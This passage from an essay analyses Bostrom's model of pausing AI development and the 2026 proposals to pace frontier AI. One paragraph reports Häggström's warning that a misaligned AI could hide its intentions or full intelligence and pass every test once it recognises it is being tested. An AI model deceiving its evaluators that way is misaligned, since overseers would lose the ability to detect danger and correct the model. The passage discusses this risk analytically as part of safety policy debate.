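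That last reply justifies doing the calculation, but it leaves open who counts as the patient when one company's decision could kill everyone, including people who would have refused the operation.

Another reader asked about a deal that would extend the lives of 3% of humanity to 1,400 years and kill the other 97% now. The formula for life expectancy gives the same result for this deal as for a 97% risk that everyone dies, and the deal is better for future generations because some people survive. Bostrom replied that the 97% threshold is only the point where life expectancy stops rising, and that the simple model leaves out fairness and much else. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to progress.

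Even a small concern for later generations makes the best wait much longer. One reader recalculated the simple model for people who would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for those generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait grew from 8 months to 11 years. The risk would by then be about 6%, and these people's life expectancy would be 1,008 years instead of 1,120.

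Combining Binder's rule with Bostrom's four phases gives a more extreme result. Suppose again that AI's risk is 50% today and general AI is ten years away, but that the only harm from waiting is a 0.1% yearly risk to humanity. The best plan is then to use all ten years before general AI and pause for about 53 years afterwards. Hurrying has no advantage, because the pause would be long enough to get the whole burst of safety progress, and the years before general AI add more to safety than the last years of the pause. No one should expect a pause to hold for half a century while chips improve, so people who take this view have a strong reason to slow hardware progress as well.

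Even for people alive today, the case for hurrying depends on their having no other way to live much longer. With general AI available now and an AI risk of 80%, Bostrom's best pause would grow from 6.3 years to 18 if medicine had already brought everyone's death rate down to 0.07% a year. One reader thought he should have estimated the chance of such a medical breakthrough. Bostrom agrees that it would justify a longer wait, but notes that progress has been slow so far. He adds that AI short of superhuman level might speed up that progress, which is another reason to pause late instead of early.

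### Does safety research really speed up?

Bostrom chose the rates for the four phases to illustrate an argument, and nobody has measured them. Altman, as well as Goertzel and Pitt, had already relied on the idea that people learn more about safety from working systems.

In a passage that Häggström quotes, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls people who don't build AI systems every day "wildly miscalibrated" about how often neat theories of AI behavior turn out to be wrong. If he is right, much of the safety research done before general AI will concern problems that never arise, and will miss some that do. Häggström replies that if Amodei's laboratory work has given him good reasons to expect the predictions of danger to fail, he should explain them.

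The evidence on whether AI can do safety research is mixed. AI is best at tasks whose answers a computer can check, including some safety work, such as searching a program for security flaws. But METR found no use for the tests of AI ability that models designed, and safety researchers would need similar work from a general AI during a pause. If AI becomes able to improve AI before it can judge whether AI is safe, the burst of safety progress may come too late to help.

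The AI could also deceive the people who study it. Häggström warns that a misaligned superhuman AI might recognize its situation and hide its intentions or its full intelligence, and he sees early signs of such awareness in current systems. Bostrom's tests are unreliable only by chance, so a dangerous AI will probably fail eventually if developers repeat them often enough, but an AI that knew it was being tested could pass every time.

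Some safety research also has to happen in order, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue. A million copies of a general AI can examine a million parts of a system at once, but they can't learn in a week whether the system still behaves well after a year of use, or start an experiment that depends on the result of an unfinished one.

Laws and institutions are slower still. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists problems such as the rights of digital beings and the division of resources in space, and warns that AI may force the world to settle them far faster than human institutions are designed to work, with no time for long deliberation or trial and error. Countries would also have to negotiate any treaty that makes a pause possible before the pause begins.

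Time before general AI is better for treaties, basic theory and training researchers, while time afterwards is better for finding the faults of a particular system. Bostrom's model treats all this work as one quantity. In the scenario with 5% progress a year before general AI, a month in the first phase after general AI is worth about 23 months before it, and a month in the second phase is worth about 6. Later months are worth no more than months before general AI.

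These ratios allow a rough test of the proposal to build general AI early. In the earlier example of a software explosion, finding the software in 2030 instead of 2040 lengthened the interval between general and superhuman AI from less than a month to 14 months. At Bostrom's rates, 14 months of research after general AI cuts the risk by 46%, the same as ten years of research before general AI plus about one month after it. So even with a large burst of safety progress, building general AI ten years early makes AI no safer in this example, and superhuman AI arrives about nine years sooner.

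A deliberate pause reduces the risk much more. If general AI arrives in 2040 and its developers wait 1.3 years before letting it improve itself, the risk falls by 69%. The same pause after an early general AI reduces it by 48%.

The difference between working before and after general AI may also be less sharp than the model assumes. Researchers already study systems that can do much of what a general AI would do, and use them in their research. Some of the burst may therefore be happening now, so hurrying would gain less of it.

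### Who could hold a pause

Bostrom prefers that the leading developer slow down voluntarily, using up its lead. This needs no new regulator, and the pause ends when a rival catches up, so it can't turn into a permanent ban. But he estimates current leads at a few months, which would cover the 3.6-month phase when safety research is most productive but not a pause of 1.3 years.

Bostrom is wary of longer pauses, which require government action. A national ban might exempt the military or stay in force long after it was needed, and a global ban might require an enforcement system that becomes oppressive. He is more hopeful about a limited agreement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a set time and inspectors check that the biggest AI data centers are idle.

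The timing would be difficult even with such an agreement. In *Import AI 445*, Clark writes that critics might compare a pause at the last moment to catching a falling knife, which fails if the hand closes too early or too late. Developers may disagree about when they have a general AI, because AI's abilities advance unevenly. The leading company also has the most to gain from deciding that it is not yet time to pause.

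### The proposals of 2026

Several proposals made in 2026 would slow the last stretch of AI development without stopping it completely.

In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such tools could make a late pause possible, because governments can't limit how fast AI improves AI unless they can see it happening. Building the tools wouldn't slow AI development by itself, and chips would keep accumulating until governments used the tools. They would help with the hardware problem only if they could also limit how much compute goes into automated research.

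Amodei proposes a more specific plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. A law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies, and would let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. According to the Axios article *AI leaders beg*, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

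The wait comes where Bostrom would put it, after a powerful model exists and before that model speeds up research. At the rate of his first phase, 60 to 90 days of safety work would cut the risk by 18% to 26%. The world's stock of chips would grow by about a fifth to a third in the same time, which is a small overhang.

The effect would be larger if companies had to wait before every big step. Suppose five steps separate the first general AI from superhuman AI and would take five months in total without waits. The waits would add 10 to 15 months, making the interval three or four times as long. Chips would multiply by about 2.7 to 4.4 during the waits, which would probably speed up the later steps. The plan would also fail if companies made many modest improvements, none of which counted as a much stronger model.

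Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limiting AI's ability instead of setting waiting times. As The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want AI companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing their safeguards are good enough. They said they would rather never build superhuman AI than surrender human control. Their suggested measure, from Pachocki, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

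In principle, a limit of this kind works better than a ban on large training runs as computing power grows. A company with ten times as many chips still couldn't exceed the limit, and when the limit rose, it could advance only as far as the next one. But because perplexity is a property of a single model, companies could use all their new chips to run more copies of a model within the limit, or to let each copy think for longer, and enough copies might do superhuman work together.

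Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected to the measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, but also released Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate. Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and that companies could easily manipulate it. A limit on perplexity would also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at difficult tasks without making it better at predicting text. If Kaplan is right, the extra hardware would go into progress that the limit doesn't cover. A broader set of tests might solve this, but the most important abilities, such as research judgment, are the hardest to test.

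The other proposals depend on voluntary agreement or on laws not yet passed. The closest proposal in the US Congress to a general speed limit on AI development is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, it would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models harm others in unintended ways, and let the government block dangerous models and require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

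A speed limit, like a rising cap that replaces a pause, would prevent a sudden jump as long as the government enforced it. But as hardware built up, companies would have more to gain each year from breaking the limit or persuading Congress to repeal it, and foreign developers not covered by the law could use their own chips freely.

Most of the draft's measures would also take 18 months to start. If recent trends continued, the world's stock of AI chips would grow sixfold in that time, and the length of the tasks that AI can complete would double five times. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the giant in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. If the first general AI arrived before the law took effect, the months in which Bostrom expects safety research to be most productive could pass before the government had any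 power to slow AI development.
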